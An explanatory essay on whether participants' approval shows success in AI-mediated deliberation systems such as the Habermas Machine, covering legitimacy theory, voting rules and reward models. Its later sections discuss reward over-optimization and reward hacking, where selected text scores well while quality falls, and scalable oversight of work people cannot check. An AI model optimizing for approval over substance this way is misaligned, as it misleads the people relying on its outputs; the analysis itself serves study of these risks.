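# Participant approval as a measure of success in AI-mediated deliberation

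## AI-mediated deliberation and what participants are asked to approve

In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system collects people's views on a question and writes or selects text meant to express what those views have in common. Researchers have built such systems for small groups who disagree about public policy, and for large samples of the public whose views are meant to guide an AI model's behaviour. Designers often cite participants' approval as evidence that their systems work. Approval here means any favourable judgment by a participant, whether a rating, a ranking, a vote or a survey answer. These judgments differ considerably in what they can establish.

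*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into four stages: eliciting people's input, reflection, structured exchange, and synthesis. Three of the best-known systems, the Habermas Machine, Collective Constitutional AI and moral graph elicitation, mainly cover the first and last stages, gathering views and turning them into text. Participants do not talk to each other directly in any of the three.

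### Five people and the voting age

Suppose five people in the UK disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. Three are for it and two against. Each privately writes a paragraph giving a position and some reasons. A language model uses the five paragraphs to draft a group statement, a short text meant to express the group's common ground. The statement might be roughly that sixteen-year-olds have a stake in decisions about their future, that there are fair doubts about whether they are ready to vote, and that any change should wait for better civic education in schools. All five read it and say what they think of it.

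In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system for this kind of exchange called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A language model drafts candidate statements, and a reward model (trained on human judgments to predict how much a person will like a text) predicts how each member of the group would rank them. The system sends the winner of this simulated election to the group, whose members can criticise it and receive a revision. The experiments, with 5,734 participants, date from 2023 and used a now-old language model, but later work still takes them as its reference point.

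In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 US adults to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They kept the proposals with the highest group-aware consensus, a score calculated by multiplying together each opinion group's estimated rate of agreement with a proposal. They then trained a model on the resulting list of principles, its "constitution".

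Moral graph elicitation starts with an interview. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot ask 500 Americans how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as a request for advice about an abortion. The chatbot condensed each interview into a values card, a short description of what the person pays attention to when making that kind of choice. Participants also voted on whether one value was wiser than another in a given context, and these votes link the cards into a network called the moral graph.

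### Who approves what

| System | Who approves | What they approve, and when | What the approval is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Group members | Ratings of each group statement, for personal agreement and for quality, before and after the critiques | Evidence of success; quality ratings also pick out training examples for the drafting model |
| Habermas Machine | Group members | A ranking of the same statements | Choosing the group's winning statement; training the reward model |
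| Habermas Machine | Group members | A choice between the first winner and the revised winner, near the end of a round | Evidence that critique and revision help |
| Habermas Machine | Outside raters | Ratings of finished statements for clarity, fairness and other qualities | Evidence independent of the group |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Members of the public | "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on single proposed principles, before training | Selecting the principles |
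| Collective Constitutional AI | Hired raters | A choice between two models' replies, after training | Comparing the models' helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Moral graph elicitation | The person interviewed | Their own values card, at the end of the interview | Admitting the value to the graph |
| Moral graph elicitation | Participants | "Yes", "no" or "not sure" on whether a person in an AI-written story became wiser by changing values | Drawing the links of the graph |
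| Moral graph elicitation | Participants | Survey answers about being represented and treated fairly, after taking part | Evidence that the process is legitimate |

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments judged a finished text about their own dispute, while those in Collective Constitutional AI voted on proposals one at a time, before anyone had assembled them into a constitution. Huang and colleagues then merged similar proposals and reworded them as training instructions, trying to change as little as possible. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Participants did not vote on the final wording, the whole list or the trained model, and the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model follows its principles.

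Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants in their moral graph process felt well represented by it, counting a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. When they asked about fairness, they showed each participant their own value and two of its neighbours, out of 85 values in the graph. Someone can truthfully answer yes to both questions without having a view on most of those values.

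These figures can't be compared to judge which process did better. The lowest consensus score that got a principle into the public constitution was roughly 0.72, and that score estimates agreement with a sentence across opinion groups. The 89.1% is the share of people who felt represented.

The table also omits predicted approval, which no person gives. The Habermas Machine selects candidate statements by predicting how participants would rank them, and participants see only the statements it selects. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation itself to AI representatives, on the grounds that human attention limits how much people can read and write. If a representative ranks the statements, its ranking is a prediction of what the person it represents would think, and someone has to check that prediction before it can count as the person's approval.

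### Four kinds of approval

*Personal agreement* is the most direct kind. Tessler and colleagues measured it with endorsement ratings, which are answers on a scale to the question "do you personally agree with this statement?"

*Judged quality* is how good a rater thinks a statement or its argument is, regardless of the rater's own opinion on the issue. The same participants rated quality separately, with instructions to set their own opinions aside, and outside raters with no stake in the group's dispute also rated it.

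A *preference* ranks one text above another but does not show how much a person likes either. Someone who dislikes two statements can still prefer one of them, as can someone who is delighted with both. The comparison between the Habermas Machine and human mediators rests partly on preferences, so the endorsement and quality ratings collected alongside them matter.

*Satisfaction with the process* is a participant's judgment of whether the system represented their view correctly and treated everyone fairly. This judgment may depend very little on the resulting text.

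In the voting-age group, the member who most wants to keep the age at 18 gives the statement 3 out of 7 for agreement because it does not rule out a change she opposes. She gives it a 6 for quality because it states her worry accurately and the step from that worry to civic education makes sense. She chooses it without hesitation over a rival draft that calls for votes at 16 by next year, and in the closing survey she says that the process was fair. All four answers are honest and consistent with one another. A study that reported only her preference would count her as a supporter of a statement she disagrees with. A keen supporter of votes at 16 could equally agree with every word of a statement and think it badly argued.

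In practice, the kinds of approval overlap. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a group statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, a form of "settled disagreement", rather than because it matches their view. In that case, an endorsement rating partly measures satisfaction with the process, however the question was worded.

Participants can also approve a card on conditions that are not recorded in the count of approvals. One participant in the moral graph study, a Christian opposed to abortion, received a card titled "Religious Adherence", which would have the chatbot help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it on the condition that it applied only to Christians, because encouraging someone in another faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot explained that the card was personal and would not govern conversations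 with everyone. The participant replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended. The card refers to "the user's" religious beliefs without limiting them to Christianity.

Experimental evidence suggests that statements of different quality can win similar support. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had 44 university students draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers to win as much support as possible from a panel of 90 people interviewed earlier. Some students could listen to the panel members' reasons in their own voices, while the others saw only how support shifted with each draft. Both groups reached about the same average support, 70 to 75%, but the students who had heard the reasons wrote statements that scored higher on a rubric for being specific, giving reasons and acknowledging other views (0.46 against 0.35 on a scale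 from 0 to 1). One student without access to the reasons described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself" to gain support.

The study is small, and acknowledgment of other views was the only separate part of the rubric that showed a statistically significant difference. More important here, a language model predicted the support from the interview transcripts, and no panel member voted on the students' drafts. The experiment demonstrates that a writer can get the same predicted approval with worse statements. This matters for any system that selects its text by predicted approval, as the Habermas Machine does.

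### Three readings of a high score

If the scores are high and come from real people, there are at least three things they might reflect.

People may approve of a statement because it is well reasoned, meaning that it gives sound reasons, deals with the opposing arguments and reaches a conclusion that the reasons support. This is the hopeful reading, and it is close to the idea behind the Habermas Machine's name, that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. If it is right, approval can stand in for deliberative quality, which is how well people give reasons, weigh opposing arguments and connect their reasons to their conclusions, judged by some standard other than their approval.

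Participants may also approve a statement merely because they find it acceptable. People will go along with a statement that doesn't require them to give anything up, whether or not it is well reasoned or substantive. This need not be a failure. Tessler and colleagues describe their system as a "caucus mediator", one who meets each party privately and then makes a proposal designed to be acceptable to all, and in a negotiation such a proposal may be exactly what the parties need. But acceptability depends on how well a text fits a group, and a text can be acceptable without containing any argument.

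The remaining candidate is fluency, the ease with which a text is read and understood. Language models write smooth, orderly prose, and smooth prose can make people judge a text more favorably regardless of its content. One of the Agora students was surprised by how much small changes in wording affected the predicted support.

A high score by itself fits all three. They separate only when somebody changes one thing and holds the rest still:

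| Change to the statement or the group | If approval tracks good reasoning | If it tracks mere acceptability | If it tracks fluent wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions and reasons, clumsier prose | Little change while the argument stays intelligible | Little change | Falls |
| Same position and polish, but with the reasons cut or replaced by bad ones | Falls, especially in quality ratings | Little change | Little change |
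| Same polish, but a firmer position under which somebody loses | Holds where the reasons support the firmer position | Falls, mostly among those who would lose | Little change |
| Same statement, shown to a group with different views | Quality ratings hold; personal agreement may fall | Falls if the new group finds the position intolerable | Little change |

These predictions describe tendencies, and real results will be less clear. Clumsy prose can make an argument harder to understand as well as annoy the reader, so a drop in approval after a bad rewrite supports the fluency reading only if readers still understood the text. Both readings could also be true of different measures, with quality ratings depending on fluency and personal agreement on acceptability. Some comparisons cannot distinguish the two readings. Candidates drafted by one model are likely to be about equally polished,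 so ranking them reveals little about the effect of fluency. An AI's statement and a human's may differ in reasoning, position and polish at once, so a preference for one does not show which difference caused it.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests one version of the acceptability reading, that group statements win support by being vague enough for each side to read its own view into them. It measures ambiguity by how much simulated raters disagree about what a statement would permit or prohibit in concrete cases. In four public consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, it found no significant link between ambiguity and support from both opinion groups. For Habermas Machine statements from groups that had started out divided, vagueness seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without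 winning over opponents. As ambiguity rose, the share of "strongly agree" answers fell, "slightly agree" and neutral answers rose by about as much, and the share of disagreeing answers changed only modestly.

The evidence is correlational and relies on the simulated raters, whose scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of human raters in the one domain where Dong and colleagues compared the two. That domain was university speech rules, not these consultations or the Habermas Machine's topics. Still, the evidence makes it less likely that statements win agreement by being ambiguous. It doesn't address the possibility that a clear statement wins agreement because it commits people to very little. For example, "Parliament should hear from teachers before it decides on the voting age" leaves hardly any room for interpretation, and both sides could sign it.

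## Why approval is taken as a sign of success

Designers rely on approval partly because they have little else to measure. A researcher can mark a system's physics answers right or wrong, but there is no known correct group statement on a contested question of value, such as whether to lower the voting age. Tessler and colleagues worked with about 5,500 questions of roughly this kind. They could have asked experts to write model answers, but they would then have had to defend their choice of experts, and experts know less than the members of a group of five strangers about what those members have in common.

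For some purposes this is a good argument. Group statements in the Habermas Machine experiments took the form "we believe...", which is inaccurate if two of the group's five members don't believe it. When the question is whether a system has found common ground, which is the first thing Tessler and colleagues set out to test, personal agreement is a nearly direct measure. The argument is weaker when approval is used to support a bigger claim, such as that the group deliberated well or that its statement should guide policy. The lack of an answer key is also a limited problem, because it affects only the conclusion. A reader who doesn't know whether sixteen-year-olds should vote can still notice that a statement about the voting age cites a false figure or draws a conclusion its reasons don't support.

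Approval is also quick and easy to measure. In a round of about 15 minutes on one question, each participant writes an opinion and a critique, and rates and ranks several statements. The ratings and rankings are numbers, which a developer needs to train a reward model, and within one project the same rating question works for a statement by an AI, a human mediator or an earlier version of the system. Measuring reasoning takes more work. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) describes how researchers who use one such measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, must work through long interviews and media coverage just to write the survey.

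Tessler and colleagues open their paper with a further reason, that people need agreement before they can act collectively. As stated, this is too strong, because parliaments and electorates regularly act on majority votes while the minority remains unpersuaded. They do need the minority to accept the decision's authority, and political philosophers have written a good deal about when such acceptance matters.

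### Acceptance in theories of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate, roughly, when the people who make it have the right to make it, which gives even those who disagree a reason to go along with it. Many philosophers tie that right to acceptance by the people the decision affects, though they rarely mean the kind of acceptance a survey would record.

Jürgen Habermas's version is the discourse principle, which holds that a norm, meaning a rule for how people should act, is valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse (Habermas, 1998). This agreement is hypothetical, and it has to include everyone concerned, even people who never hear about the discussion. For Habermas, a discourse is an exchange of reasons under demanding conditions: nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to speak and means what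 they say, and the only pressure on anyone is that of the better argument.

The principle still gives designers a reason to ask actual people. Immanuel Kant thought that a person could test a moral rule alone, by asking whether everyone could follow it. Habermas objects that people who live very differently can't reliably imagine one another's situations, so each of them has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. A philosopher's guess about what others would accept can't replace that test, and by the same reasoning neither can a reward model's prediction. The simulated election inside the Habermas Machine relies on such predictions, so it fits poorly with his argument, even though participants then judge the winner for themselves.

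John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), set a related test for political power, which is used properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse. For Rawls, reasonable citizens offer others fair terms and keep to them, and they accept that sincere people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. Freedom of worship can therefore pass the test even if someone rejects it because they believe only one faith is true. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), requires a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, so one must settle who qualifies before counting anyone's approval. On either account, a tally of actual approvals proves little by itself, because a panel can unanimously approve a rule that no reasonable outsider could accept, and a rule can be justified even when people whose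 objections don't qualify reject it.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when it reflects what citizens want, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems. Later writers added "throughput", the quality of the process in between. Ceppa (2022), in *Jurgen Habermas. The New Digital Public Sphere*, finds the same vocabulary in Habermas's late work, where the deliberative quality of opinions depends on the process that connects input and output.

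A vote on a proposed principle in Collective Constitutional AI is an input, and a survey answer about fairness is a participant's view of the process, or throughput. An endorsement rating is harder to classify. It records whether a text matches what people think, so it is mostly a check that the text still reflects their input. Although the rating comes at the end, it doesn't measure output legitimacy in Scharpf's sense, which depends on what happens once a decision takes effect, and nobody lowered a voting age because of these statements.

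### An hour online and ideal conditions

Habermas Machine sessions meet some of Habermas's conditions rather well. Everyone gets five minutes and up to 200 words to write an opinion, and each person's predicted ranking counts equally, so no confident speaker can dominate. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report surveys in which participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and, more than half the time, felt that they had influenced the outcome.

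The sessions fall far short of the other conditions. The average opinion was 65 words long. Participants did not reply to one another, so they saw the group's reasons only in the model's wording, and nobody had to answer an opponent's objection. The sessions also left out some of the people concerned. All the participants were adults, so no sixteen-year-olds took part when groups considered lowering the voting age to 16.

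To infer acceptance under ideal conditions from a high rating in such a session, one must assume that the people who approved would still approve if they knew more, heard the best objections and had time to think about them, and that the affected people who were absent would approve too. This is fairly plausible where participants have had settled views for years and know the arguments on both sides, but much less so where they first considered the question that afternoon or where the burdens fall on people outside the group. A researcher could test part of this assumption by giving half the participants a briefing, their opponents' best arguments and a day to think, then asking everyone to rate the statement again.

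Results from deliberative polling hint at what such a test might find. Organisers give a representative sample of the public balanced information and structured discussion, and measure opinion before and after. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), citing work by the political scientist James Fishkin, reports that about 70% of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. Those are views on an issue, and a person can change them while still approving of the same statement. But when so many people change their views, researchers have to show that approval is stable rather than assume it.

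What participants know about the system also matters. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they may not have known how it chose them. Joshua Cohen, a leading theorist of deliberative democracy, and Henrik Kugelberg raised this point in a letter to *Science*. According to a summary by the research lab MINT, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that trust in the Habermas Machine may come from a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. If someone's approval would disappear once they understood the ranking method, it isn't the kind of acceptance that any of these theories is about.

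Defenders can fairly answer that elections don't meet Habermas's conditions either, yet few people conclude that election results carry no authority. The useful comparison is then between AI-mediated deliberation and what an organisation would otherwise do, such as run an opinion poll or hold a meeting of its own policy staff. That standard is sensible, but it makes the claim comparative, so an average rating of 6 out of 7 can't support it without the rating that the alternative would have earned.

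### How the designers argue

Huang and colleagues, who built Collective Constitutional AI, cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral views can regard as fair and would endorse on reflection. He opposed trying to find the true moral theory and build it into AI, because people disagree deeply about morality and many would end up living under someone else's doctrine.

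A public vote on proposed rules is one natural way to look for such principles. But voters may think carefully about a rule, or barely at all, before clicking. Agreeing with a rule also isn't quite the same as judging it fair, and a majority can sincerely agree with a rule that treats a minority badly. Multiplying agreement rates across opinion groups guards against this when the minority forms a distinct group in the voting data, but not when it is too small or scattered to do so.

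Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman make endorsement part of their definition of success. One of their six criteria for a good alignment target (what developers train a model towards) is legitimacy, meaning that the people a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. Only the study's participants could endorse anything, and a widely used chatbot affects far more people. But the moral graph also tries to capture more than current approval. Participants vote on which values are wiser, which is closer to asking them what they would accept after learning more than what they accept now.

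The designers of the Habermas Machine can also appeal to fair process. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that mediation could produce a "meta-consensus", in which people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they don't fully agree with its content. If that happens, approval reflects acceptance by people who wanted a different outcome, and democracies value such acceptance. Meta-consensus usually has a stricter meaning. As Flechtner explains, the political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek introduced the term for agreement about which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which options are open, among people who may still disagree about what to do. People can accept a process as fair, such as a coin toss, without agreeing on any of these things.

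If an endorsement means "I can live with this, the process was fair", as the defence holds, it is no longer evidence that the group shares the view in the statement. Researchers can't count one answer as proof of both, though a separate question about fairness would help to tell them apart. The losing side in an election also gives up something it wanted when it accepts the result, whereas participants in these experiments gave up nothing, because no policy depended on the text. Tessler, Evans and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if a policy did depend on it.

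### Agreement as a goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine misread Habermas, who never said that anyone should steer deliberation towards agreement. People who argue in good faith have to be open to reaching agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically. This condition applies to how they talk to each other and doesn't require them to end up agreeing. In his late work, Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". Ceppa reads that work similarly, as holding that politics aims to establish the legitimacy of majority decisions and that discussion starts from protest and dissent.

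This seems right as a reading of Habermas, but it is a weak objection to the machine itself. The designers could answer it by changing the name, and a group that has to issue a joint text has good reason to want help finding one, whatever Habermas thought.

The more serious charge is that the system's legitimacy rests entirely on its output. Palomo Hernández argues that a session counts as a failure if it ends with participants discovering that their positions are irreconcilable, although in ordinary deliberation that might be progress. This is partly overstated, because the system has to produce a winning statement but the group doesn't have to agree with it, and disagreement would lead to low endorsement ratings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also allow for statements of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They describe the outputs as proposals that participants can revise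 or reject, which partly answers Palomo Hernández's further complaint that the machine treats its result as final when democratic decisions should stay open to challenge. The criticism still applies to the training target, because the designers aimed for maximum endorsement, so a statement that exposes a real conflict is rewarded only if participants like it.

The best reply to the whole charge is that a process nobody approves of also fails. Suppose the five people in the voting-age group argue well for a week and then all reject the statement meant to represent them. The statement doesn't express what they share, and anyone who still called it legitimate on Habermas's principle would have to explain why people who had reasoned so well all rejected it. Palomo Hernández can accept this and claim that deliberation can strengthen democratic legitimacy even when it ends in disagreement. That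 claim is compatible with making approval one test a process must pass, but not with treating approval as proof that the reasoning was good.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the system takes preferences as given. On this view, people should work out what they want during deliberation, by giving and hearing reasons, but the machine searches for text that fits what they already wanted. The article calls this utilitarian because the designers add up everyone's expected agreement. That description fits a 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine, which combines rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's. The main objection still applies to both systems, since both work from predicted preferences that nobody has had to justify.

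*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the process more favorably. It says the critique round encourages people to move past their first opinions and that they collaborate indirectly through the shared text, even if the result is "a very controlled form of deliberation". Palomo Hernández worked from the published design and did not observe any sessions, so how much people reconsider their opinions in them is still an empirical question.

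Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about what sort of agreement a consensus-generating system produces, whether that agreement is morally inclusive, what kind of rationality it contains, and what happens to practical autonomy, people's capacity to settle for themselves how to act. The designers can answer the first worry by saying that they claim only a thin kind of agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues take "common ground" from linguistics, where it means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. This aim is coherent, but it limits what a high rating can show, because approval of a thin agreement isn't evidence of a deeper one. The worry about rationality also remains largely unanswered, since the designers acknowledge that the original design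 set aside the substance of people's opinions in favour of combining them fairly.

The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and after the critiques the system tended to give minority views more than proportional weight. These data on inclusion cover minorities inside the group but not everyone else the question affects.

The worry about autonomy is harder to answer. Zaghouani takes Volpe's point to be that people lose autonomy when they can't contest how a system represents them. Participants can write critiques, which the system uses to revise the statement, and they can still rank the revision last. But they don't see how the reward model ranked the candidate statements on their behalf. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people these predictions and letting them correct mistakes, which would answer a good part of the objection.

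Zaghouani, who complains that some existing systems conflate endorsement with legitimacy, proposes to keep approval and add other terms to it. The system would choose the statement *s* with the highest value of

α · Endorse(*s*) + β · Cov(*s*) + γ · Div(*s*) − δ · Era(*s*)

Cov measures how well the statement covers each cluster of opinion, Div how well it covers minority clusters in particular, and Era how much it omits from important critiques. The Greek letters are weights, and participants' representatives would help set limits on them beforehand. The design has no experimental results yet. A popular statement would lose points for ignoring a minority but not for being poorly argued, because none of the four terms measures the quality of its argument.

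## How approval ratings train and select statements in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine uses approval to train its two models and then to choose which drafts a group sees, before approval is reported as a result.

### From opinions to a final choice

The drafting model is a version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. It takes the members' opinions and generates 16 candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues pair it with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, which takes one member's opinion and one candidate and outputs a score for how much that member is likely to agree with the candidate. In a group of five, scoring every candidate for every member gives five predicted rankings of the 16 candidates.

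The system counts these rankings as ballots under the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of its rivals wins. Sometimes no statement does, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The rule then compares the strength of the chains of victories. Near-identical statements don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

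Participants normally see several statements, each the winner of its own simulated election. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, gives the usual number as four. Predicted approval has by then narrowed 64 drafts to these four. Participants rate them for agreement and quality and rank them, and a second Schulze count, this time of real rankings, picks the group's statement.

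Members next write critiques of the winner. The drafting model receives the critiques along with the original opinions and the winning text, and the cycle of drafting, simulated election, rating and ranking repeats. Finally, members choose between the first winner and the revised one. In three groups of experiments, they chose the revision 64 to 68% of the time.

People might favour a revision simply because they had put effort into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 245 new participants write critiques and then judge statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques, even after the researchers controlled for length.

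### What each rating trains

Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model further on earlier statements that participants had rated highly for quality, with an average above 5 out of 7 according to the LessWrong explainer. They repeated this over three rounds, with new participants each time.

The rankings train the reward model. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers statement *i* to statement *j* is

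1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two statements' scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. There is only one reward model, which makes its predictions personal by conditioning on each member's opinion. Its training also included a secondary task of predicting whether people had rated a statement's quality high or low. The questionnaire keeps agreement and quality apart, but the model that selects statements learned from both.

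In ablation tests, which remove parts of a system to see how much each matters, Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement. The gain therefore comes mainly from choosing among drafts. These drafts are probably about equally polished, so fluency is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

### The 2022 predecessor

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the first version of this system with 3,211 participants in the UK. Their stated objective was to maximise a group's expected approval. A reward model predicted each member's agreement *u*ᵢ, and a "social welfare function" from economics combined the *n* predictions into one score:

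W = [ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

α sets how strongly the score penalises inequality between members. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian. At α = 1, it is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratings. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the rating of the least satisfied member, a rule associated with Rawls. The main system used the ordinary average to choose among 16 drafts.

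In more than 70% of comparisons, excluding ties, group members agreed more on average with the system's statements than with those of Chinchilla models that had received only instructions or a few examples. Those baselines were weak by later standards, so the figure is little guide to how a well-prompted current model would do. In 40.8% of cases where a question had divided a group, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

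The same fine-tuned model without the selection step was a more informative baseline. On the scale of the researchers' regression, selection raised agreement by 0.12, while fine-tuning had raised it by 0.40 over prompting with examples. On unfamiliar topics, selection raised it by 0.26 and fine-tuning by 0.35. Better drafting therefore mattered more than selection in 2022, but selection mattered more in the later system. The two systems differed in their voting rule, training data and reward model size, so the reversal has no single obvious cause.

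Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned on quality rather than agreement so that the drafts would keep taking different positions for the reward model to choose between. They say they don't know exactly why people preferred the selected statements. Those statements also received more top ratings for quality, so they may have been better written in general.

### One set of ratings, three winners

Suppose the reward model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly for three statements about the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16 now, B would lower it once schools teach civics better, and C would have Parliament hear from teachers before deciding. The group again has three supporters of votes at 16 and two opponents, and they rate agreement from 1 to 7:

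| Statement | Three supporters | Two opponents | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 2, 2 | **5.0** | 4.2 | 2 |
| B | 6, 5, 5 | 5, 3 | 4.8 | **4.7** | 3 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | **4** |

Statement A has the highest average rating. It also beats each of the other two by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks it. A rule that protects the least satisfied person picks C. The geometric mean picks B, which is also the only statement that four of the five participants agree with (a rating of 5 or more). In Bakker and colleagues' formula, A wins when α is below about a third, B wins between that value and 2, and C wins above 2.

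"Highest approval" therefore doesn't identify a statement until someone chooses a rule for combining the five people's preferences. The rule determines how far three people's enthusiasm can outweigh two people's objections, and more data about their preferences can't show which rule to choose.

Each rule also has a weakness. Under averaging, the two opponents can defeat A by exaggerating. If both rate it 1 instead of 2, its average falls to 4.6 and B wins, although nobody's order of preference has changed. The Schulze method uses only rankings, so this exaggeration would not change its result, but it would also still pick A if the opponents found A intolerable.

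The critique round in the Habermas Machine partly makes up for this by giving minority views more weight than their share of the group. Minorities averaged 29% of a divided group, and their views had a weight of 0.36 in the revised statements.

Bakker and colleagues tested the three rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member. In the one comparison that stood out, statements chosen for the average did better for the least satisfied member than statements chosen to protect that person. The researchers suggest that statements with a high average already tended to please dissenters. The reward model may also have predicted dissenters' ratings too imprecisely for the rule to make a difference. The choice of rule matters only when the drafts include something like A and C and the predictions distinguish between them.

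### When predicted approval stops being a good guide

A reward model is a proxy for the people whose judgments trained it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimization as optimizing a system against its proxy so heavily that the score keeps rising while actual quality stops improving and eventually gets worse.

Even without further training, a system can favor texts that its reward model overrates. In best-of-N selection, the system drafts N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Some drafts score well because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. As N grows, so does the chance that at least one draft is badly overrated. The Habermas Machine's simulated election is a group version of this method with N = 16.

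Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much selection a given amount of rating data can support. A large reward model stood in for the true judge, and smaller models learned from its comparisons and then chose among as many as 8,192 answers. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K measures the pressure of selection. For best-of-N, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 8.0 for 8,192. Once K exceeds log M, searching harder brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. More ratings help, but slowly: in this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

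The decline also occurs where answers can be marked right or wrong. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that, with enough candidates, the proxy score keeps climbing while correctness peaks and then falls. A reward model's high average accuracy doesn't rule this out, because selection depends on the few candidates with the highest scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall, but also reports a more pessimistic selection method that kept improving as the number of candidates grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows for other patterns, in which true quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

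*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example of over-optimized text. After training on a proxy reward, a legal model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions, while its answers became 86 words longer on average and gained citations and legal jargon. A group statement could in principle similarly drift towards phrases that sound balanced and reasoned.

For the Habermas Machine, two gaps matter. Predicted approval can differ from actual approval, and actual approval can differ from good deliberation.

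The evidence on the first gap is fairly reassuring. Real participants endorsed statements selected from 16 drafts more than drafts taken at random, though this doesn't show that selecting from 1,000 would be better still. Collecting new ratings between training rounds also helps, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. In Bakker and colleagues' study, the second round of data improved the reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

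Tessler and colleagues ran several checks that don't rely on the reward model:

- They evaluated the system with new participants, including on 12 topics that they had kept out of the drafting model's training. The groups who preferred its statements to human mediators' 56% of the time were also new.
- They registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results afterwards.
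- They had 155 outside raters judge the statements.
- They converted opinions and statements into numerical representations of meaning, and found that 96% of statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions on the question.

The first two checks guard against results that hold only on the training data or come from a lucky analysis. The outside raters weren't defending a position, but they too gave their impressions of a text. Only the numerical analysis doesn't rely on anyone's approval, and it locates a statement between two sides without assessing its argument. The second gap therefore remains largely open. The designers acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and the people who hold them might well endorse it.

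### A thousand opinions

Tessler, Evans and colleagues want such systems to serve much larger groups. The amount of text that leading models can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so they can now read a thousand opinions together. That is still hard for a person, because a thousand opinions at the experiments' average of 65 words each come to 65,000 words, the length of a novel.

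A participant who reads a statement drawn from 1,000 people's opinions can say whether she agrees with it and whether it mentions her own concern, but she can't tell whether it is fair to the other 999 people or includes a view that none of them expressed. With a group of five, a researcher could at least compare the statement with every opinion in a few minutes.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues call this a scalable oversight problem, a term from AI safety for the difficulty of supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably check. As checking gets harder, training on people's judgments becomes more likely to reward work that only looks right. The designers warn that aiming for endorsement in large groups could also produce bland statements.

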